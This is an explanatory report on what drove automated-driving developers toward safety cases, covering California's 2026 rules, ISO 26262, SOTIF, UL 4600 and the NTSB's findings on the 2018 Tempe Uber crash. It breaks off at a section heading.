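# What drove automated driving's turn toward safety cases: crashes, regulators, insurers, investors or standards

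## What developers adopted, and how to test what caused it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least within set conditions. Developers fit these systems to taxis, freight trucks and shuttles, and first test them on public roads with a person on board who can take over. For years, the safety evidence outsiders saw was mostly how many miles the vehicles had driven and how often the system had disengaged, meaning that automated driving ended and a person took control. Between about 2018 and 2026, many developers moved to writing safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Crashes, regulators, insurers, investors and standards bodies are all plausible causes of that move.

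California shows the change most plainly, because the state collected disengagement counts by law and then stopped. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits developers need, explains its 2026 rules in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, where it says disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old rule counted every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one with careless drivers. The new rule counts only takeovers by a test driver because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

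Developers in California must still log test miles before they can deploy. Under the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase for a light vehicle, or 500,000 for a heavy one, and must also prepare a structured, written safety case. The law firm Covington calculates in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the phases total 100,000 miles before a light vehicle can enter driverless commercial service, and a million for a truck, 200,000 of them in California.

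### A shuttle and the low sun

A hypothetical small driverless shuttle runs between a railway station and a campus, and one stretch of its route heads southwest. On clear winter afternoons, the low sun shines straight into the forward camera and washes out the picture, so for a few seconds the software cannot detect a person on the crossing. Developers adopted four practices in these years that address this problem in different ways.

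ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means protection against harm from faults in electrical and electronic parts or software. It covers a loose camera cable, a frozen image or a crashed processor, but not glare, because glare can occur when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) expressly excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a part does its job when it works as built.

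A camera that is working but cannot see falls under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), an approach that grew out of driver assistance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers shortfalls in specification and in performance. It would be a specification shortfall if nobody at the shuttle company wrote down that the camera must cope with a sun just above the horizon, and a performance shortfall if somebody did but the camera still could not cope.

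UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, contains criteria for judging a safety case and prescribes no particular camera or design. An assessor who applies it to the shuttle checks whether the team considered glare and whether each statement about glare can be traced to evidence. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor must be independent but can come from inside the company, and that the developer need not show the safety case to anyone else. He describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over standards such as ISO 26262, which most teams will go on using.

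The last practice, which comes from aviation, is a safety management system (SMS), a company's standing arrangements for finding, deciding on and correcting safety risks. Suppose a remote assistant, who helps the shuttle from a control room, sees her screen turn white with glare at four in the afternoon. The SMS sets out whom she tells, who may suspend the afternoon service, who fixes the camera and who checks the fix. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the text of the 2026 rules, names four components of an SMS (safety policy objectives, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion). It also requires the developer to give examples of incidents it detected and how it dealt with them. Internal reporting matters more here because the state might never hear of the glare. The same text defines a reportable system failure as a "malfunction" but then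 includes cases where driving performance is merely degraded, so a company could argue either way about whether it must report a test driver taking over in low sun.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Rasmus Adler and Michael Klaes of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE set out the anatomy of such a document. An assurance case (the wider term; a safety case is an assurance case about safety) has three elements, according to Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*: a top-level claim, an argument that supports it, and the evidence on which the argument stands. For the shuttle and the sun, with invented numbers, the three might run like this:

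- Claim: during its service hours the shuttle stops for anyone on a crossing, low sun included.
- Argument: the software notices when the camera picture washes out and slows the shuttle to walking pace, and at that speed a short-range radar alone gives enough warning to stop.
- Evidence: in 300 runs on a test track in June, with a dummy on the crossing and the evening sun ahead, the shuttle stopped every time.

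The argument reads well but depends on an unstated assumption. The engineers tuned the glare detector on pictures taken in June on a dry track. In December the sun is lower at rush hour, and wet asphalt reflects its light into the lens. The argument holds only if the detector also trips under those conditions, and nobody wrote that assumption down or tested it. Adler and Klaes give a similar example from factories. A safety function that detects workers with an infrared camera works only if their body heat shows through whatever they are wearing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear. The shuttle company could test in winter, add another sensor, or remove the late afternoon from its operational design domain (the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours for which it designed the system), and each choice would change the argument.

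People skip the middle element, the argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the York safety researchers Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan criticise a published safety case template for an AI model in which evidence supports a claim directly, with no reasoning in between. Without the argument, the shuttle's case would be only a claim and 300 successful runs, and a reader would have nowhere to look for the missing December.

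The safety case is much older than driverless vehicles. Feakins and colleagues date its first formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to fields including healthcare and high-rise building safety. It suits what they call goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the company argues how its particular system meets it, rather than following a rule that prescribes the means. Safety engineers expect the document to be maintained from the start of development until the system is decommissioned. When it isn't, they call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

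Developers also had a technical reason to use safety arguments. Older standards for machinery assign each safety function a level and list the measures that go with it. Adler and Klaes point out that the strictest level has a target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, while image classifiers and similar learned models commonly err between once in ten and once in a thousand, so even at best they fall short by a factor of ten. No checklist of measures closes that gap, so engineers have to argue, for each system, that everything around the model makes up for its errors. Some developers may therefore have written safety cases simply because nothing else fitted the technology, which makes outside causes harder to identify.

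### Degrees of adoption and levers

A company that "adopted safety cases" may have done so to any of five degrees. The differences matter because a pressure strong enough to make a company publish a brochure may be far too weak to make it delay a launch.

Joining a committee that writes a standard takes some engineers' time and commits a developer to nothing. Publishing a framework goes further, since outsiders can then hold the company to what it wrote, but what it wrote may be vague. For nearly a decade the federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has encouraged developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments. Covington notes that developers tended to submit high-level narratives, which NHTSA neither approves nor comments on. A developer goes further still if it makes its launch depend on a finished safety case, because an unfinished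 case can then cost it money. The best sign of this degree of adoption is a delayed launch. Letting outsiders assess the case is a separate step. UL 4600 allows an internal assessor, so a company's report that it conforms to the standard doesn't show that anyone outside the company reviewed the case.

The last degree of adoption is submission required by law. It is the hardest to avoid, but it doesn't always bring the closest scrutiny. California requires a comprehensive description of the safety case, including an explanation of how the evidence supports it. The California DMV dropped the idea of collecting all the evidence because it would be too technical and voluminous. The department evaluates what it receives and may bring in outside experts to help.

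A lever is an outside pressure that may make a developer adopt a safety practice. If a given lever caused the adoption, the record should contain evidence specific to that lever.

| Lever | What should appear if it drove adoption |
|---|---|
| Incidents | Adoption soon after a serious crash, first and deepest at the company involved, with changes that answer what went wrong |
| Regulators | Adoption that follows the drafting of rules, clusters where a permit depends on it, and mirrors the items on the permit form |
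| Liability and insurance | Policies, premiums or settlements that refer to the practice, and more of it where the developer itself would pay for a crash |
| Investors | Adoption ahead of funding rounds or stock listings, and questions about it from the people putting up the money |
| Standards bodies | Adoption after a standard appears, in the standard's vocabulary, among committee members first and in every state where they drive |

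Several of these predictions overlap. Regulators usually get involved after a crash, and they borrow from standards, so a developer that acts a year after a fatal crash fits at least two rows of the table.

### Five tests

Political scientists approach this kind of problem with process tracing, the close examination of evidence within a single case to find out what led to what. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by how much it can prove, with examples from a Sherlock Holmes story about a murdered horse trainer. A hoop test can rule out an explanation but can't confirm it. One suspect carried a possible weapon, which keeps him on the list but isn't enough to convict him. Smoking-gun evidence can confirm an explanation, but its absence doesn't rule the explanation out. The drugged supper came from the trainer's own household, so the plot must have begun there, but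 the household could still have been involved if the supper had come from elsewhere. A straw in the wind, such as a bill for an expensive dress in the dead man's pocket, only makes an explanation more or less likely. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Single pieces of evidence that can do this are rare, but several weaker ones together may have the same effect.

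Five tests for the levers follow from this.

One test is whether a pressure came before the decision it is supposed to explain. A crash in March cannot explain a decision taken in January. This is a hoop test, meaning that failing it rules the pressure out for that decision, but passing it often means little, because in a busy decade nearly every decision follows some crash, some draft rule and some new standard. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, adds that passing a hoop test counts for more when the condition is rare. The test also has to allow for anticipation. Developers could read California's proposed rules a year before the state adopted them, so a pressure should be dated from when developers could first have known about it.

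One test is whether the people who decided to adopt a safety case named the cause. A memo written before the decision, recording that the insurer would not renew without a safety case, comes close to a smoking gun. A press release written afterwards is only a straw in the wind, since companies prefer to give flattering reasons. Mahoney argues that failing a smoking-gun test hurts a hypothesis when such evidence is normally easy to find. Companies like to advertise the standards they follow, so silence about a standard is some evidence that it was not the cause. Silence about insurers is much weaker evidence, because few companies would announce that an underwriter had forced them to act.

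One test is whether developers adopted a practice where its suspected cause was absent. If a developer wrote a full safety case in a state that required none, a legal requirement in that state was not necessary for it. The test cannot show that such a requirement has no effect elsewhere. Clear examples of absence are also rare, because a company that operates in several states may write one safety case to suit the strictest of them.

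If a lever was present but had no effect, it was not sufficient by itself, although it may still work in combination with others. California has required developers to carry $5 million of coverage since 2014, but for most of that time no permit rule there required a safety case, so the duty to carry coverage did not by itself bring a duty to argue for safety. The California DMV's new text keeps the $5 million sum and also accepts a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance, so some developers may never have had to persuade an underwriter of anything. The rule is not evidence of what insurers asked for in private.

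Shared wording is the best clue to what influenced an adopted text. California's legal definition of a safety case calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case", and the established definition that Feakins and colleagues quote from older safety engineering has the same three adjectives in the same order. This is strong evidence of where the drafters got their wording, although the two texts could both have copied a third. It is much weaker evidence of why the drafters wanted a safety case. Departures from a model are also informative. Covington reports that commenters objected to the breadth of California's requirement, which went beyond the definition in UL 4600, and that the DMV rejected the objection. This suggests that the breadth was the department's own choice, even if it took other parts of the requirement from existing standards.

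### Timeline

- 1965: The safety case enters formal use in the British nuclear industry.
- 2011: ISO (2011) issues the first edition of ISO 26262, on functional safety.
- May 2014: California issues rules for test permits, with $5 million of insurance, as Autoblog (2014) reports.
- March 2018: An Uber test vehicle kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.
- 1 April 2018: California's rules for deployment take effect, according to the California Code of Regulations.
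- December 2018: ISO publishes the second edition of ISO 26262.
- January 2019: ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) appears as a preliminary specification, ISO/PAS 21448.
- December 2019: The voting draft of UL 4600 appears.
- 2020: Underwriters Laboratories publishes the first edition of UL 4600.
- August 2021: A second version of UL 4600 enters committee review.
- June 2022: ISO publishes ISO 21448 as a full standard and withdraws the 2019 specification.
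- 25 April 2025: The California DMV opens its proposed rules to public comment.
- 3 December 2025: The DMV publishes a first set of changes to the proposal.
- 21 January 2026: The DMV publishes a second set of changes.
- 28 April 2026: California adopts the rules, including the required safety case.
- 1 July 2026: California police gain the power to issue notices of noncompliance to developers.
- August 2026: Aurora and Kodiak are among the first to receive California permits for testing heavy trucks, and the Teamsters union sues the DMV over the rules, as Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, reports.

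## SOTIF: a standard that grew out of driver assistance

SOTIF began among the engineers revising ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, and their first published text was mainly for ordinary cars with driver assistance. Automotive IQ's *SOTIF*, an undated article from a conference organiser, traces the project to a sub-working group within the revision that ISO published in December 2018. Neither the article nor ISO's foreword identifies who proposed the group or gives the year.

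Their reason is better documented. In its 2019 introduction, ISO points to the growing number of functions that depend on sensors and complex algorithms, and explains that such a function can be dangerous even without a fault. Yoshida (2019) reports the same motive in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*. Bergenhem, Johansson, Söderberg and colleagues (2015) had already argued in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* that automated driving would make it harder to show that a list of safety requirements was complete, and recommended amending ISO 26262.

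### The gap in ISO 26262

Suppose a car with radar-based emergency braking crosses a steel bridge. The metal returns a strong radar echo, the software mistakes it for an obstacle, and the car brakes hard with traffic behind it. As with the glare in the shuttle's camera, nothing has broken. ISO 26262 presupposes that the intended function is safe, as the Renault safety expert Chaussis (2021) explains, so a team could follow it faithfully and still sell this car. The SOTIF drafters knew of this problem, since ISO's 2019 text lists "radar braking in metal bridges" among the limitations that call for special test drives.

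ISO (2022) treats shortcomings such as a radar braking for bridges separately from the design faults covered by ISO 26262 because they need different measures, though it acknowledges that they could also be read as design faults. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the change as an extension, noting that ISO kept the old definitions of risk and safety and added SOTIF as a new term.

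The standard's two main terms are functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance, and triggering condition, the specific circumstance that turns the shortfall into a dangerous reaction. In the example, the insufficiency is the radar's poor ability to tell a bridge from an obstacle, and the triggering condition is the approach to the bridge. Insufficiencies also occur outside the sensors. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of software that plans a car's path, includes limited computing power and limited steering force.

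### One bridge through every step

Developers who use the method sort driving scenarios into four areas. The bridge changes area as they learn about it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car brakes correctly for a stopped truck in a test | Engineers know that the car brakes for the bridge |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered a situation, but the car copes | The car would brake for the bridge, but nobody has found out |

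Engineers aim to shrink both hazardous areas and then argue that what remains is small enough. They reduce the known area by improving the system or restricting its use. They reduce the unknown area by searching for new cases, which become known once found. ISO asks them to reduce the unknown area as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort", which leaves much to judgement.

The 2019 SOTIF text analyzes the example of an emergency-braking radar that can misread manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans. The same steps can be used for a radar that misreads a steel bridge.

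The engineers first write down what the function should do, how the system works and which limitations they already know. They then ask what harm unwanted braking could do, leaving its cause for later. The car behind might hit the braking car, and whether its driver can avoid that depends mostly on the gap. Under ISO 26262, the team would give the hazard an integrity level, a grade that fixes how strict the safety measures must be. SOTIF has no such grade, although severity and controllability can still guide the amount of testing. The team also decides what risk it will accept. One option is the French principle GAMAB, under which a new system should be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones.

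They look for causes only at this stage. They can start with the radar's known weaknesses and ask which roads would expose them, or start with a list of road features and ask which would cause radar errors. Either method can identify the bridge. If few cars cross it, the braking hardly shows in figures for the whole fleet, but someone who commutes over it faces the hazard every day. For this reason, ISO treats a structure that always causes excessive braking as potentially unacceptable, even when the average risk is low.

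To fix the problem, the team could improve the software, add a different kind of sensor or restrict the function. In ISO's example, the developers limit how hard or how long the car brakes on a false alarm. The method also requires them to estimate how the change affects the intended function. In this case, weaker braking helps less in a real emergency.

Next the developers test the fix against the hazards they know about. For metal bridges, ISO suggests repeated drives under varying conditions and a test-track set-up that imitates the bridge. The team retests every release against any trigger that has caused dangerous behaviour in testing. In ISO's radar example, the developers eliminate every known false alarm except braking for a moving drinks can. They accept this because they assume cans rarely roll in front of cars. The example gives no figure for how often this happens, but the assumption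 is written down, so a reviewer can challenge it.

### How far to drive for hazards nobody has found

Other structures may fool the radar too, and the team cannot test for what it hasn't thought of. It therefore drives a long way under varied conditions and looks at how often the car brakes without cause. The 2019 text derives the distance from accident statistics. Let N be the number of cars in a country, K the distance each covers in a year and A the yearly number of rear-end collisions. There is then one such collision every N × K / A kilometres. If a share P of false brakings ends in a collision, and C is a safety margin, the tolerable distance between false brakings is

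D = P × C × N × K / A

ISO does this separately for each speed range and estimates P by simulating one car following another, with realistic gaps and reaction times. In an invented example, 10 million cars each drive 15,000 km and have 50,000 rear-end collisions in total, or one per 3 million km. If one false braking in ten causes a collision and the margin C is 1, the system may brake falsely once per 300,000 km.

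A test must be longer than that to give much confidence. Another annex gives the distance that a car has to cover without a single unwanted event as

τ = −ln(1 − α) / λ

where λ is the target rate and α the desired confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the example needs about 900,000 km. A false braking early in the test may force the team to do more than simply start again. ISO accepts that such distances can be impractical and allows simulation and experience with similar systems to replace some of the driving.

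Under SOTIF, test miles support one claim, about the hazards nobody has found. The developer has to justify how many miles are enough and show that they represent the roads the car will use, so reporting only the total miles driven is not sufficient.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) highlights the standard's warning that triggering conditions and driving scenarios are generally not independent. If the steel bridge is also the busiest road in town, cars follow each other more closely there than elsewhere, and a calculation from average gaps understates the risk. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds two possible readings of "hazardous event" in the 2022 standard, and a circular account of hazardous behaviour, which relies on terms that are themselves defined using hazardous behaviour. If one company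 counted every false braking and another counted only those with a car close behind, their rates would not be comparable.

At the end, the team recommends accepting the system for release, accepting it on conditions or rejecting it. In the 2019 text, only the objectives are binding, and ISO lets a developer claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it has met them. Such an argument is close to a safety case for one class of hazard. The 2022 edition goes further. ISO describes it as a "general argument framework", and its bibliography includes a paper on Goal Structuring Notation, a way to draw safety arguments as diagrams. A carmaker that followed SOTIF was therefore learning to write part of a safety case, whether or not it used that term.

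### From assisted drivers to empty seats

ISO published the first edition, a 54-page preliminary specification, on 9 January 2019, according to its catalogue. ISO intended it for emergency systems and for Levels 1 and 2 on the industry's scale of automation, where a human driver must monitor the road throughout. ISO also allowed its use at higher levels, where the system monitors the road, but warned that extra measures might be needed.

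In one example from ISO's 2019 text, a lane-keeping system might steer the car wrongly while the driver, trusting it too much, has both hands off the wheel. The text's remedy is a sensor that detects this and a warning to hold the wheel. That is sensible in a family car, but a driverless taxi has no driver to warn. A taxi developer could use the text's search for triggering conditions, but would need another solution wherever the text relies on the driver.

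ISO lists the vote on a draft of the full standard as running from 20 January to 14 April 2021. Chaussis expected publication in the first quarter of 2022, but the standard came out on 30 June 2022, according to its ISO catalogue entry. The new edition ran to 181 pages and covered Levels 1 to 5. ISO also added a clause on watching for problems once customers use the function, and brought remote assistance into scope where it can create a hazard. The working group for functional safety began work on a successor on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. By July 2026 the successor was a working draft, according to ISO's project entry.

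### Did a crash start it?

The Tempe crash of March 2018 was almost certainly not the reason the group behind the SOTIF specification formed. ISO published the specification less than ten months later, and in that time a new group would have had to form, agree on a method, draft the text and get it approved. Automotive IQ's account describes the group as part of a revision that ISO finished in 2018, which makes it even less likely that the group started after the crash. The article mentions Uber, but as a reason consumers distrusted self-driving cars. The crash may still have made more people want the document.

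The Florida crash is harder to rule out. In May 2016 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver assistance drove into a truck crossing the highway, and the driver died. The crash resembles the cases SOTIF covers because the system did not respond to a visible obstacle while the driver was supposed to be supervising it.

A small piece of evidence suggests that the project may be older than the crash. Automotive IQ quotes researchers from Volvo and SP, a Swedish research institute, on "the SOTIF initiative" and on the need to complement ISO 26262 with further refinement of requirements. Bergenhem and colleagues recommended much the same in 2015. If the quotations come from their paper, the initiative had its name before the Florida crash, so the crash cannot have prompted it. Automotive IQ gives no source for the quotations, so tracing them to the 2015 paper remains a plausible guess.

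The published text offers little evidence that the Tesla crash in Florida shaped the standard. The 2019 edition names no crash in its introduction, clauses or worked examples. Its most detailed calculation concerns a car that brakes when it shouldn't, whereas the Tesla failed to brake when it should have. Engineers had been working on unintended braking for years. ISO's 2022 bibliography includes a June 2012 talk in Berlin on judging the severity of unintended deceleration. Some details do fit the Florida crash. The 2019 introduction gives an inattentive driver using Level 2 automation as an example of foreseeable misuse, and a later clause describes a camera blinded by afternoon sun. Yet these are ordinary worries for anyone who designs driver assistance, and the standard also cites an older European code of practice on the subject. The drafters may well have discussed the crash in meetings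 without writing it into the standard. On the published evidence, the crash is at most a possible source of urgency, and the spread of sensor-based driver assistance explains the content better.

### Carmakers took it up first

Carmakers and their suppliers already worked to ISO 26262, and SOTIF reached them through the same committee and in much the same vocabulary. In November 2019, ten months after the first edition, French industry representatives presented PFA's *Safety Argumentation for Automated Vehicle SAE Level of Automation 3 and 4*, a position paper from a working group that included Renault, PSA and the supplier Valeo. The paper states that development "shall comply with ISO/PAS 21448". The group wanted a shared catalogue of scenarios and a numerical acceptance criterion, for which it first turned to French motorway accident data. The paper is evidence that the group published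 a framework, but not that any of these companies held back a launch because its SOTIF work was incomplete. A white paper on automated driving that BMW Group hosts also lists the 2019 specification among its referenced standards, which is weaker evidence still.

For these companies, the influence of a standard is hard to separate from that of regulators. ISO presented the work to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles within weeks of publishing it. The session report on ISO's *Safety of The Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (2019) records that the regulators noted its convergence with their own activities. By 2022, the British standards body BSI (2022) was calling SOTIF a key aspect of approving vehicles for sale and suggesting that UN regulations might cite the standard. BSI had an interest in saying so because it sells copies, but a carmaker that needed approval in Europe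 had reason to prepare early. Product-liability law, particularly in Germany, gave manufacturers another reason to follow published standards. In the United States, NHTSA sponsored a study of the 2019 method that did not require anyone to use it. The study applied the method to a generic motorway system at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over.

All this evidence of early uptake comes from the established car industry. It doesn't show whether software-led developers such as Waymo and Aurora were using SOTIF in 2019, or when they first cited it. Their engineers could have read the specification as easily as carmakers' engineers could, and they faced the same problems with glare and misleading echoes. But because the specification so often relied on an attentive driver, it had less to offer companies that planned to remove the driver, at least until ISO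 widened it in 2022. There is therefore a good case that standards bodies were a cause of the turn toward safety cases among carmakers, but the evidence from SOTIF doesn't establish this for developers of driverless taxis and trucks.

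## The Tempe crash and what Uber changed after it

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system (ADS). The fullest account is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

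The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where the pedestrian crossed. The car was traveling at about 45 mph on its second lap of a test loop, with one operator in the driver's seat. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. In the terms of SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), this was a functional insufficiency rather than a fault.

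### Why the car did not brake

The software tracked the pedestrian until the crash without ever recognising her as one.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stay still or travel along the next lane |
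| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Move into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It then usually treated her as stationary, or as traffic that would continue along its own lane. Uber's engineers had also not programmed the software to assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, so it could predict such a crossing only from the observed movement of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian.

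The car's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The car was designed to hold off emergency braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, though no alert told her to. If the car could still avoid a collision after that, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

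In any case, with its rate of increase limited to 5 m/s³, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and ATG said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research in Britain found much the same on a test track, where a standard XC90 either missed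 a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

That left the operator to intervene, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react.

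### An inadequate safety culture

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that ATG contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against their complacency, and it traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The board's other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

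People get worse at watching for a machine's failures the more reliably it works, a well-studied problem known as complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had made her task harder in the autumn of 2017, when it removed the second person from its test cars so it could run more of them. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. Uber must have known about the danger, because it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018 and fired nine of them.

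ATG had over 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in it.

By then ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and ATG used motorised dummies to train them for it, yet the software still did not assign these pedestrians the goal of crossing. This shows why miles driven are weak evidence of safety. A safety case for these tests would have had to include the claim that the operator would catch what the software missed. A reviewer could then have asked for evidence, and the camera footage would have counted against the claim.

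### Six recommendations

The board adopted its report on 19 November 2019. In letters dated 11 December, NTSB (2019) asked each recipient to reply within 90 days. A later NTSB web page, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, gives closing dates for only two of the six recommendations.

| Number | Recipient | What the board asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing, or planning to test, a developmental ADS on public roads | NHTSA declined in March 2020; no closing date |
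| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports continually and decide whether the safeguards are appropriate, including the monitoring of operators | NHTSA declined in March 2020; no closing date |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | No closing date |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | No closing date |
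| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do what the board asked of Arizona | Closed 15 December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Complete a safety management system for ADS testing | Closed 26 April 2024 |

None of the six recommendations calls for a safety case. The one to Uber calls for a safety management system (SMS) with at least four components. Safety policy sets out methods, processes and responsibilities. Safety risk management determines when a risk needs a new or different control. Safety assurance continually checks whether the controls work and looks for new risks. Safety promotion covers training and communication. The NTSB found ATG deficient in all four at the time of the crash. For instance, ATG had cameras that could have served for safety assurance but hardly used them. The four components come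 from the Federal Aviation Administration, so the appearance of nearly the same four in California's 2026 rules doesn't prove that California took them from the Tempe recommendations.

The board asked Uber to "complete" an SMS because ATG had already begun one. Aurora, the developer that bought ATG, states in an interview with the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, that the board closed the recommendation as "Exceeds Recommended Action", a grade Sumwalt agreed was rare. Sumwalt left the post in 2021, which conflicts with a closing date in 2024, so either one date is wrong or the later one records some further step. Because Aurora already owned ATG when the interview took place, the closure is weak evidence of how much Uber itself finished.

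The recommendations changed little at NHTSA. The acting administrator's reason, in his reply of 6 March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020), was that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information. He called voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to transparency and safety, and asked the board to classify his response as acceptable. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* explains that the transport department must by law answer the board in writing but need not follow its recommendations. The board raised the matter again in February 2021, in NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). NHTSA eventually proposed a voluntary scheme for evaluating these vehicles in its *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024).

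### What Uber changed, and when

Uber stopped all automated testing on public roads on 19 March 2018, the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state. In May Uber closed its Arizona programme and laid off almost 300 workers, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*.

ATG then reviewed itself and commissioned an outside review. The outside reviewers told it to develop an SMS with help from people who had expertise in one, to appoint senior managers for operational safety and operator training, and to check on operators unannounced. On 2 November 2018 it sent NHTSA a voluntary self-assessment. Automated testing resumed on 20 December, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. (Transport Topics puts the return to testing in July 2018, perhaps counting cars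 that people drove by hand.)

By the time testing resumed, ATG had made these changes, as the NTSB records:

- The software kept an object's history when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- The one-second delay was gone, and the car braked hard even if it could only soften a crash. Braking could build up at 20 m/s³, so it reached 7 m/s² in about a third of a second.
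- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. ATG had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command would take priority.
- Each car carried two operators, and a camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.
- A new safety department, separate from the development teams, ran operator training and operational safety, and any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

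ATG also reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time, though ATG, like Volvo, was testing its own product.

The SMS took longer. When ATG described its plan to investigators in May 2019, it expected to need four to five years. On 16 July 2019 ATG published its Safety Case Framework under a Creative Commons licence, as Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) reports. The board did not release its evidence, more than 400 pages, until that November, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. On 28 August 2020 Uber filed an expanded safety report, which *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) describes as its first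 major attempt to allay criticism since the board's findings. Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora in December 2020.

### What explains the Safety Case Framework

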